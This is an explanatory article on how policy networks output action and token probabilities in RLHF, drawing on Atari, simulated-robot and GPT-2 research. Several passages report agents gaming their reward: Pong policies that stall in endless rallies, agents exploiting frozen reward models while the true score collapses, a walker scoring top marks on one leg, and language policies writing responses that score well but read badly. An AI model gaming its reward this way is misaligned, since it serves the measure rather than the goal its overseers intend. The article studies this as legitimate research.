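# Policy networks and action probabilities in reinforcement learning from human feedback

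## What a policy network does when the reward is learned from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a neural network, called the policy network, on people's judgements of its behaviour. The policy network selects the next move in a game, or the next piece of text in a chatbot. People pick the better of two examples of its behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy network so that its behaviour scores higher.

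The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to compute success from the robot's sensors. A person could not practically score everything the robot does, because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers trained a reward model to do the scoring, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to the language model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the release of ChatGPT with making the method widely known.

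### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the policy network receives a state, which describes the current situation, and selects an action.

In the Atari game Pong, for example, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The state is the picture on the screen. Christiano and colleagues used the last four frames because a single frame doesn't show where the ball is heading, and they shrank each frame to 84 by 84 pixels. The actions are the joystick positions.

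*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prompt asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3). The response is the full sequence of tokens after the prompt.

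A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state, written π(a|s). On some frame of Pong it might give "up" 0.6, "stay" 0.3 and "down" 0.1, and the program then draws one of the three at random in those proportions. For a language model, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

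These products shrink fast. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a product of about 0.001. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is one reason training code works with log-probabilities.

A trajectory is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one run. The reward is a number attached to a step, and the return is the total reward from some step onward, usually with later rewards counted for less:

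G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. According to Lambert, language-model training usually sets γ to 1 and gives one score to the whole response. The standard language setup is also simpler because the episode ends after the model responds to a prompt from a dataset, whereas each move in a game produces a new screen.

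### Why a policy outputs probabilities

A policy network outputs action probabilities because they change smoothly with its weights, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. If the network simply took the action with the highest score, a tiny change to its weights would usually change nothing and occasionally flip the choice. The course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* therefore require a policy that is differentiable in its parameters, and training uses the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out that if the state contains everything relevant, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other, so chance is not needed for the best performance.

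Randomness also lets the policy explore. If a Pong policy always moves up, training can never reveal what reward moving down would bring. According to the slides, randomness can help even after learning, because a mixture of actions may beat any fixed choice when two different situations look identical to the network.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the possible actions a.

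The Pong probabilities above have an entropy of about 0.90 (using natural logarithms). Three equal probabilities would give 1.10, the maximum for three actions, and complete certainty would give 0. In their simulated robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues added a small entropy bonus to the training objective. Their reward model kept changing during training, and a policy that settled too early might never have tried behaviour that later scored well.

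### From comparisons to scores

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". Contractors could also declare a tie or say they could not tell. The study used comparisons instead of numerical ratings because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they rate. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

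The link from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score r(A) and behaviour B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. For game clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the two sums into the formula.

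Suppose a polite draft reply to the professor scores 1.5 and a curt one scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the polite draft.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how people choose. Each person perceives the true score of each option plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. People's answers should therefore vary when the scores are close and become nearly unanimous as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted that answers would be nearly unanimous even for easy pairs, since people sometimes misclick or misread them. They assumed a 10% chance that the answer was a coin flip. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and keeps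 any prediction from exceeding 0.95, however wide the gap.

Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices probable. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the polite draft and 1.31 if the labeler picks the curt one. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is nearly three times as large in magnitude (0.73 against 0.27). Training on thousands of pairs produces scores that reproduce the labelers' choices as well as the network can.

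The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would fit the same choices as well as scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so a score of 1.5 means nothing alone. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0. But labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares a response about a late assignment with one about cookery. A higher score on one prompt may therefore not mean a better response than a lower score on another.

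The labels are noisy as well. Labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labelers with 69.6%. So the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, though they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

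### The training loop

Once there is a reward model, training runs in a cycle. The policy acts, by playing Pong or writing responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the results. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. People compare samples of the new behaviour, and the reward model trains on their choices before the next round.

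Christiano and colleagues had the policy play, people label clips and the reward model train, all at the same time. For Atari, they began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, then asked for new comparisons less often as training went on.

The fresh comparisons matter because the policy keeps moving into situations that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. The labels came from a program that read the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the failure.

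Language-model projects have been less strict about collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues write that collecting comparisons and training the policy can alternate continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had to score responses that differed from most of those the labelers had read.

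*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for language models as generation, assessment and training. The same three stages apply to training with a verifiable reward, where a program, rather than a learned model of preferences, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Much recent research on language-model policies uses such rewards. The policy update can be identical with either kind of reward, but an arithmetic checker does not have a reward model's errors, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

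### The networks in language-model training

RLHF for language models usually involves four networks, at least when the algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the one Ouyang and colleagues used.

| Network | What it computes | Weights during reinforcement learning | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for every possible next token | Change | Answers users |
| Reference model | The same probabilities, as they stood before reinforcement learning | Frozen | None |
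| Reward model | One score for a prompt and response | Frozen | None, unless another round follows |
| Critic | A prediction of the reward still to come | Change | None |

The reward model has already been trained on the comparisons and is frozen only for this stage. The critic predicts the score, and the algorithm compares the actual score with that prediction. A score of 1.5 is better than expected if the critic predicted 0.5 and worse than expected if it predicted 3. Ouyang and colleagues started their critic from the weights of the reward model, which had already learned to score responses.

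Running and training these networks takes a lot of computation. *RPEG (2026)*, a paper on the resources needed to train reasoning models, counts six model runs in one PPO step: the policy writes a response, the other three networks evaluate it, and then the policy and the critic each train. Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning systems often drop the critic, largely to save memory, and use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

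The reference model guards against a weakness of the reward model. A policy that trains long enough against an imperfect score will find responses that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The distance measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], summed over the possible actions a.

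The divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when their probabilities match. Suppose only three tokens could open the reply to the professor, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training moves the policy to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence is about 0.09. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization (2026)* writes the full objective as the average score minus β times this divergence, computed over whole responses. A larger β penalizes the same divergence more heavily. The reference model is a frozen copy of either the pretrained model or the version also trained on human demonstrations.

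### How preferences reach the policy

The policy receives the reward only as a number, with no other information about the labelers' judgement. The basic update, as Lambert presents it, multiplies that number (or a baseline-adjusted version of it) by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. A positive number makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Human preferences can therefore affect the network only by changing its log-probabilities. Labelers may have chosen the polite draft for its courtesy, for its length, or by mistake, but if the score is 1.5 in each case, the policy gets the same update.

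The objective with the KL penalty shows how large those changes should be. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that would maximise it exactly:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms, the ideal change in a response's log-probability is its score divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, which is fortunate, given that the comparisons could not pin it down.

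The two drafts score 1.5 and 0.5, so a β of 1 multiplies the odds of the polite draft over the curt one by about 2.7, while a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. The labelers' choices are the same in both cases, so the engineers' choice of β determines whether a mild preference stays mild or nearly eliminates the other draft. Training only approximates this ideal because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to compute. The algorithm instead samples a few responses at a time and adjusts their log-probabilities batch by batch.

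## Small policy networks for games and simulated robots

The policy networks in the 2017 experiments were small by current standards. For Atari games, the final layer assigned a probability to each joystick action. The simulated robots needed a different kind of output because a motor's torque can take any value within a range. Later projects on similar tasks dropped the policy network, shrank its trainable part to a few thousand weights, or trained it on stored experience.

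### From the screen to the joystick

Christiano and colleagues took the design of their Atari policy from a 2015 *Nature* paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen. The trunk begins with three convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and a filter produces a high value wherever the input contains a particular pattern, such as the edge of a paddle. The network receives the four frames together, so a filter can also detect movement.

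| Layer | Operation | Size of output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four greyscale frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 positions at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 position at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | Every input feeds every unit | 512 |
| Policy head | One logit per action | Up to 18 |

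After each layer of the trunk, the network sets negative values to zero. The policy head then computes each action's logit as a weighted sum of the trunk's 512 outputs plus a constant. The full Atari joystick has 18 actions: nine stick positions, each with or without the fire button.

The trunk has about 1.7 million weights, and 95% of them are in the fully connected layer. Some games need far fewer weights. The Atari policy in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) had 33,500 parameters in total and scored 20.9 out of a maximum of 21 in Pong.

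Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), summed over the possible actions b.

Logits of 1.79 for "up", 1.10 for "stay" and 0 for "down" give the Pong probabilities used earlier, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Raising only the logit for "up" by 0.5 gives 0.71, 0.22 and 0.07, so the other two actions become less likely even though their logits stay the same. Statisticians call this kind of output, with a probability for each item on a list, a categorical distribution.

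Christiano and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a version of the A3C algorithm that combines experience from parallel copies of the game in each policy update. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C. Its networks typically had a second head on the trunk, the critic, whose predictions were used to estimate each action's advantage. Its Atari experiments mostly used an older trunk with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units.

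In the 2017 experiments, 16 copies of the game ran at once and the policy changed after every five steps. The training objective included an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, the value Mnih and colleagues had used. They found that the bonus discouraged policies from settling too early on a poor fixed choice. The Pong probabilities have an entropy of 0.90, so their bonus is 0.009.

### From joint angles to torques

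The simulated robots ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot's state is a list of positions and velocities, so the network needs no convolutional layers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* describes a hopping robot whose state has 12 numbers and a walking robot whose state has 18.

Christiano and colleagues do not give the size of their robot policies. The network with two layers of 64 units in their appendix is the reward model. They trained the policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the action probabilities, and used settings that had worked well on standard tasks. Other policies trained with TRPO at the time give an idea of the likely size. *Trust-PCL* (2017) used two hidden layers of 64 units. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) used two layers of 32, except for a humanoid robot, whose policy had layers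 of 100, 50 and 25.

The *Trust-PCL* network design has about 5,200 parameters when it takes 12 inputs and outputs three torques. Many policies for physical robots now have billions, because they start from pretrained models that process images and text.

Softmax needs a finite list of actions, but a torque can take any value in a range. The *Trust-PCL* network therefore outputs a mean μ for each joint, and the program draws the torque from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around that mean. The standard deviation σ, which controls how widely the torques spread, is a learned parameter that is the same in every state. Mnih and colleagues instead used a network that computes the variance from the state, so a robot can vary its movements more in some postures than in others.

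The log-density of the action is

log π(a|s) = −Σ [(aᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ + 0.919], summed over the joints i,

where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2 × 3.1416. Suppose one joint has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the program draws 0.35. The log-density is 0.26, which makes the density about 1.3.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, because it measures probability per unit of torque. The chance of drawing a torque within 0.005 of 0.35 is roughly the density there, 1.3, times the interval's width, 0.01, which gives 1.3%. The density at the mean is 3.99. For six independent joints, each at its mean with the same σ, the product of the densities is about 4,000.

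These large values are not a problem for a policy-gradient update, because it uses the slope of the log-density. In the example, the slope with respect to the mean is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.10² = 15. The update moves the mean towards 0.35 if the draw turned out better than expected, and away from it if the draw turned out worse. If a draw more than one standard deviation from the mean turns out better than expected, the update also widens the distribution.

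Entropy also differs from the discrete case because negative values are normal. A Gaussian's entropy is log σ + 1.419 per joint, which is −0.88 when σ is 0.10. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) sets a target of −6 for a simulated cheetah with six joints. The mean does not appear in the formula, so an entropy bonus acts only on σ. If σ is the same in every state, the bonus makes the robot's movements more random in every state.

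A Gaussian can also produce torques beyond what a motor allows. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) deals with this by passing each draw u through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The action is a = tanh(u), and its log-density needs a correction:

log π(a|s) = log g(u|s) − Σ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ)),

where g is the original Gaussian density. The correction is needed because tanh packs wide stretches of u into narrow stretches of a. At u = 0 it barely squeezes, and the correction is 0. At u = 2 the action is 0.964, and the correction multiplies the density by about 14.

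Soft actor-critic rewards the policy for entropy, so an error here would change what it learns. Without the correction, a very large σ would always count as more randomness, even though the actions would bunch up at the two limits.

### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

The reward model trained alongside the policy, so the same move in Pong could receive different scores early and late in training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose two policy-gradient methods, A2C and TRPO, which they expected to work better with a changing reward. Both learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. An algorithm that stores old experience would also store old scores, including some from a reward model that had been trained on very few comparisons.

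The changing reward was also why Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus on the robot tasks. TRPO normally relies on its limit on each update to keep the policy exploring, but they judged this inadequate when the reward changes. The bonus was the only TRPO setting they adjusted. They set it to 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where they used 0.001.

They also normalised the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Without this, if the outputs doubled after a round of training, the policy gradient would also double, and the entropy bonus would count for half as much relative to it.

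For the Atari games, the reward model trained on the initial comparisons for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of the policy learning bad behaviour that it could not unlearn. The program also kept only the latest 3,000 labels for training the reward model, which gave more weight to recent behaviour.

### Robot tasks, Atari games and ablations

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on eight robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward function. They hid this reward from the policy and used it only to measure success and sometimes to generate synthetic labels. They also removed other clues about the reward. They covered the Atari score with a black box, and they no longer ended robot episodes when the robot fell over, because ending them would have shown the policy that falling was bad.

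On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually led to success. On the Ant task, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because people had instructions to prefer a robot standing upright. But the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks.

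The Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons per game, and on most games these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Training with synthetic labels came close to training with the true reward on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the policy never passed the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy did better with human labels than with the true reward. A policy that moves at random seldom earns points because it rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

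The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward function. A hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Collecting every comparison at the start worked particularly badly and produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier. Replacing clips with single frames also worsened results on the robot tasks. Training the reward model on true numerical scores instead of comparisons gave much worse results on the robot tasks, where the scale of the reward varies a lot, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari. On some tasks, asking people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed, which was meant to save labels, worked worse than choosing clips at random.

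OpenAI later released code for the method, along with three algorithms. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a reward model that works with any learning agent. The next three projects show how much the policy can vary.

### Choosing actions without a policy network

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced the policy network with a Q-network. For each action, it outputs a Q-value, the predicted return after taking that action. Unlike logits, the Q-values are not passed through a softmax. The program takes the action with the highest Q-value, except with a small probability ε, when it picks an action at random. Ibarz and colleagues lowered ε from 0.1 to 0.01 early in training.

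If the Q-values for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and ε is 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.003 and 0.003. "Stay" is no more likely than "down", even though its predicted return is almost as high as that of "up". If the Q-value of "stay" rose to 2.2, its probability would rise to 0.993 and that of "up" would fall to 0.003. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. It does not use a gradient to adjust the log-probabilities of actions, so human preferences change behaviour by changing predicted returns.

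This design stores up to a million past steps, which brings back the problem of outdated scores. Ibarz and colleagues solved it by storing the steps without rewards and using the current reward model to score each batch when the program drew it.

They compared their game scores with those from the 2017 experiments:

| Game | Q-network, 6,800 labels | Q-network, 3,400 labels | Policy network, 5,500 labels | Policy network, 3,300 labels |
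|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither design did better overall. The Q-network did far better in Enduro and Breakout, and the policy network did far better in BeamRider. The table shows that learning from preferences does not require a policy network, but it can't show how much the output layer matters, because the Q-network also reused old experience and had a single reward model instead of a group of three.

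Ibarz and colleagues' main addition was to first train the agent on demonstrations by an expert player. Preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards, because comparing clips helps little when the agent never reaches anything worth preferring.

They also froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. In three games they show in detail, the predicted reward kept rising as the true score collapsed. The 2017 failure in Pong could have come from a reward model trained only on clumsy early play, but these reward models had been trained on skilled play too, and new agents still found ways to exploit them. If people kept labelling new play, they could mark down such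 behaviour once it appeared.

### A policy that a trainer can redirect quickly

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept the policy network but removed the reward model. In their method, Deep COACH, a person watches an agent move around the video game Minecraft and gives feedback of +1 or −1 as it acts. This feedback replaces the advantage in the policy update.

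A person can give only a limited amount of feedback, so the trainable part of the network had to be small. Arumugam and colleagues first trained a convolutional encoder, without feedback, to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game, then froze it. Only two fully connected layers, with at most 30 hidden units, learned from the trainer's feedback. These layers turned the encoder's 100 outputs into probabilities of moving forward, rotating left and rotating right.

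The Deep COACH agent always takes the most probable action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard for a trainer to judge. Its entropy weight is 1.5, compared with 0.01 in the Atari experiments, which keeps the three action probabilities close together. This high entropy makes the agent respond quickly to criticism rather than try random actions. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, another action becomes the most probable once its logit rises by 0.03. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its logit would have to rise by 4.6.

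This choice conflicts with the theory behind Deep COACH's updates. The algorithm reuses stored experience and corrects for changes in the policy with an importance ratio, which assumes that the agent drew its actions at random from the stored probabilities. The agent did not do so, but Arumugam and colleagues accepted the mismatch so that trainers could follow what it was doing.

The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each within 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. An older version of COACH, with a single linear layer on the same encoder, sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change it. The evidence is limited because two of the researchers did all the training, ran three to five trials per task, and slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

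### Reusing old experience with new scores

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, returned to simulated robots and to a learned reward model, but replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic. This algorithm trains a policy network and a critic on stored experience. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and the policy changes its weights to reduce the average of

α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a),

where α sets the value of randomness. The policy therefore moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, while the first term penalises it for concentrating too narrowly on them. The networks had 1,024 units per hidden layer for the walking tasks and 256 for the robot-arm tasks, well above the 64 or so that were typical a few years earlier.

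Lee and colleagues relabelled old experience, using the reward model to rescore every stored step each time the model changed. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone improved performance significantly. The changing reward had led Christiano and colleagues to methods that discard old experience, but that experience can be reused as long as its scores stay current.

PEBBLE's second change was to add a phase before any human feedback, in which the robot earns reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so people learn little from comparing two clips of it. The added phase gives them a wider range of behaviour to compare, and it improved the results further.

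In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward after 1,400 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons, but it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. A program that never made mistakes labeled these comparisons. The robot-arm tasks needed many more comparisons, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000.

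In a smaller test, the researchers labelled the clips themselves. Their hopping robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while the 2017 robot needed 900, although neither team measured how good the flips were. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward function got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but after 200 human comparisons it walked on both.

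## How a language model turns its hidden state into token probabilities

Like the policy head in the Atari network, a language model's policy head computes a logit for every action, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. But a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of at most 18 joystick actions, and its trunk is trained to predict text before reinforcement learning begins.

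In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 as a policy to continue stories in a given style and summarise articles. The model is small enough that its computation can be followed from input to output.

### From text to logits

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the 2019 code, "usually, he would" becomes 23073, 11, 339 and 561, where 11 is the comma. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

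Each token's number selects one row of an embedding table, which is a vector of 1,280 learned values. The model adds a second learned vector for the token's position so that word order can affect the result.

The vectors then pass through 36 transformer layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens. In a reply to the professor, it can bring information about the late assignment into the vector for the latest word. GPT-2 has 20 attention heads per layer (unrelated to the policy head), and each head computes its own weights for how much each earlier token contributes. The second part is a small fully connected network that processes each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, which has 1,280 numbers in every layer.

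To choose the next token, the policy head needs only the final vector at the last position, the hidden state h. The head is a matrix with one row of 1,280 weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token v is the weighted sum

z_v = w_v · h,

where w_v is that token's row. The matrix has about 64 million weights, compared with about 9,000 in the Atari policy head. GPT-2 uses the same matrix as its embedding table.

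Newer models follow the same steps at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's attention selects 2,048 earlier tokens instead of using them all. According to *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, because it sends the token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. The layer count, width and vocabulary below come from DeepSeek's published configuration.

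| | GPT-2, 774M version | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 671 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 61 |
| Width of the hidden state | 1,280 | 7,168 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 129,280 |
| Weights in the output matrix | 64 million | 927 million |

### From logits to a sampled token

Suppose the prompt ends with "Dear Professor," and the policy has written "I am". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three tokens can come next.

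| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.7 | With top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.766 | 0.731 |
| afraid | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.184 | 0.269 |
| late | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each result by the sum, 11.21. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.659 selects "sorry", one between 0.659 and 0.901 selects "afraid", and anything higher selects "late". The sampler adds the selected token to the text and runs the model again to get the next set of logits.

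Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the leading tokens. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax:

π_T(a|s) = exp(z_a/T) / Σ exp(z_b/T), summed over the possible tokens b.

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.7 gives 2.86, 1.43 and 0.14, which widens the gaps between them. "Sorry" was 2.7 times as likely as "afraid" and is now 4.2 times as likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, and with a temperature close to 0 the model almost always selects the top token.

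Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. In the example, "sorry" and "afraid" together reach 0.901, so top-p sampling with p set to 0.9 drops "late" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.901. Top-k sampling with k set to 2 would do the same.

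Large vocabularies are the main reason to truncate. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the sampler has a 5% chance of drawing one of them at each step. A response of a few hundred tokens would almost certainly contain several.

### The log-probability of a whole response

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The sampler has to run the model once for each new token because each token depends on the ones before it. The trainer already has the full response, so it can run the model once over the prompt and response together to get logits at every position. Attention uses only earlier tokens, so these logits should match the ones from sampling, apart from small numerical differences between the two programs.

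Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives the code for the next step. The logits at each position predict the following token, so the code has to shift them by one place before looking up the tokens that the sampler drew. Suppose the whole response is "I am sorry" followed by an end-of-text token:

| Token at this position | Token its logits predict | Log-probability | In the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | , | (any value) | No, it belongs to the prompt |
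| , | I | −0.22 | Yes |
| I | am | −0.11 | Yes |
| am | sorry | −0.42 | Yes |
| sorry | end of text | −0.69 | Yes |
| end of text | nothing | none | No, the code drops these logits |

The total is −1.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.24. To perform the shift, the code deletes the last position's logits and the first token so that the two lists line up. It then takes the logarithm of the softmax, picks out one value per position and multiplies it by a mask, which is 1 for response tokens and 0 for everything else. Most of the logits are used only to normalise the probabilities. For a response of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 computes about 50 million logits to obtain 1,000 log-probabilities.

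A mistake in the shift or the mask usually produces no error message. Lambert warns that the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent ones, such as including prompt tokens in the policy's loss. The policy did not choose those tokens, so rewarding or penalising it for them wastes part of the update.

Padding can also change the logits. A batch holds texts of different lengths, and the code fills the gaps with a padding token. GPT-2 had no such token in pretraining, so the 2019 code used a token ID outside the vocabulary. The code also has to hide the padding from attention and skip it when numbering positions. In Hugging Face's example, two padding tokens separate a one-token prompt at position 0 from its response, and the response still starts at position 1. If it started at position 3, the model would add different position vectors and produce different logits.

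Many programs reuse the end-of-text token as padding. Code that masks every padding token can also mask the real end-of-text token, which leaves the policy with no direct training on when to stop.

In most current systems, the end-of-text token is an action like any other, and sampling it ends the response. For the style tasks, OpenAI's 2019 code instead always sampled 24 tokens, even if an end-of-text token came up earlier, and then cut the text at a full stop near the end. OpenAI's later summarisation code stops at the end-of-text token.

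### Matching the distribution that the sampler used

The trainer needs each token's log-probability under the distribution the sampler drew it from, including any temperature or truncation. Otherwise, the average update includes a component unrelated to the reward.

The reason is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits. For the sampled token, it is 1 minus that token's probability, and for every other token, it is the negative of that token's probability. If the sampler draws "sorry" in the example, the gradient is +0.341 for "sorry", −0.242 for "afraid" and −0.099 for "late". If it draws another token, the gradient for "sorry" is −0.659. At temperature 1, the sampler draws "sorry" 65.9% of the time, so the positive and negative gradients for "sorry" cancel on average (0.659 × 0.341 = 0.341 × 0.659). If all three tokens receive the same reward, the average policy update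 is therefore zero, as it should be.

If the sampler uses a temperature of 0.7 and the trainer does not, the sampler draws "sorry" 76.6% of the time, and the average gradients become +0.107, −0.059 and −0.048. With a constant reward of 1, training then raises the policy's probability of "sorry" even though every token receives the same reward. A constant reward of −1 lowers it.

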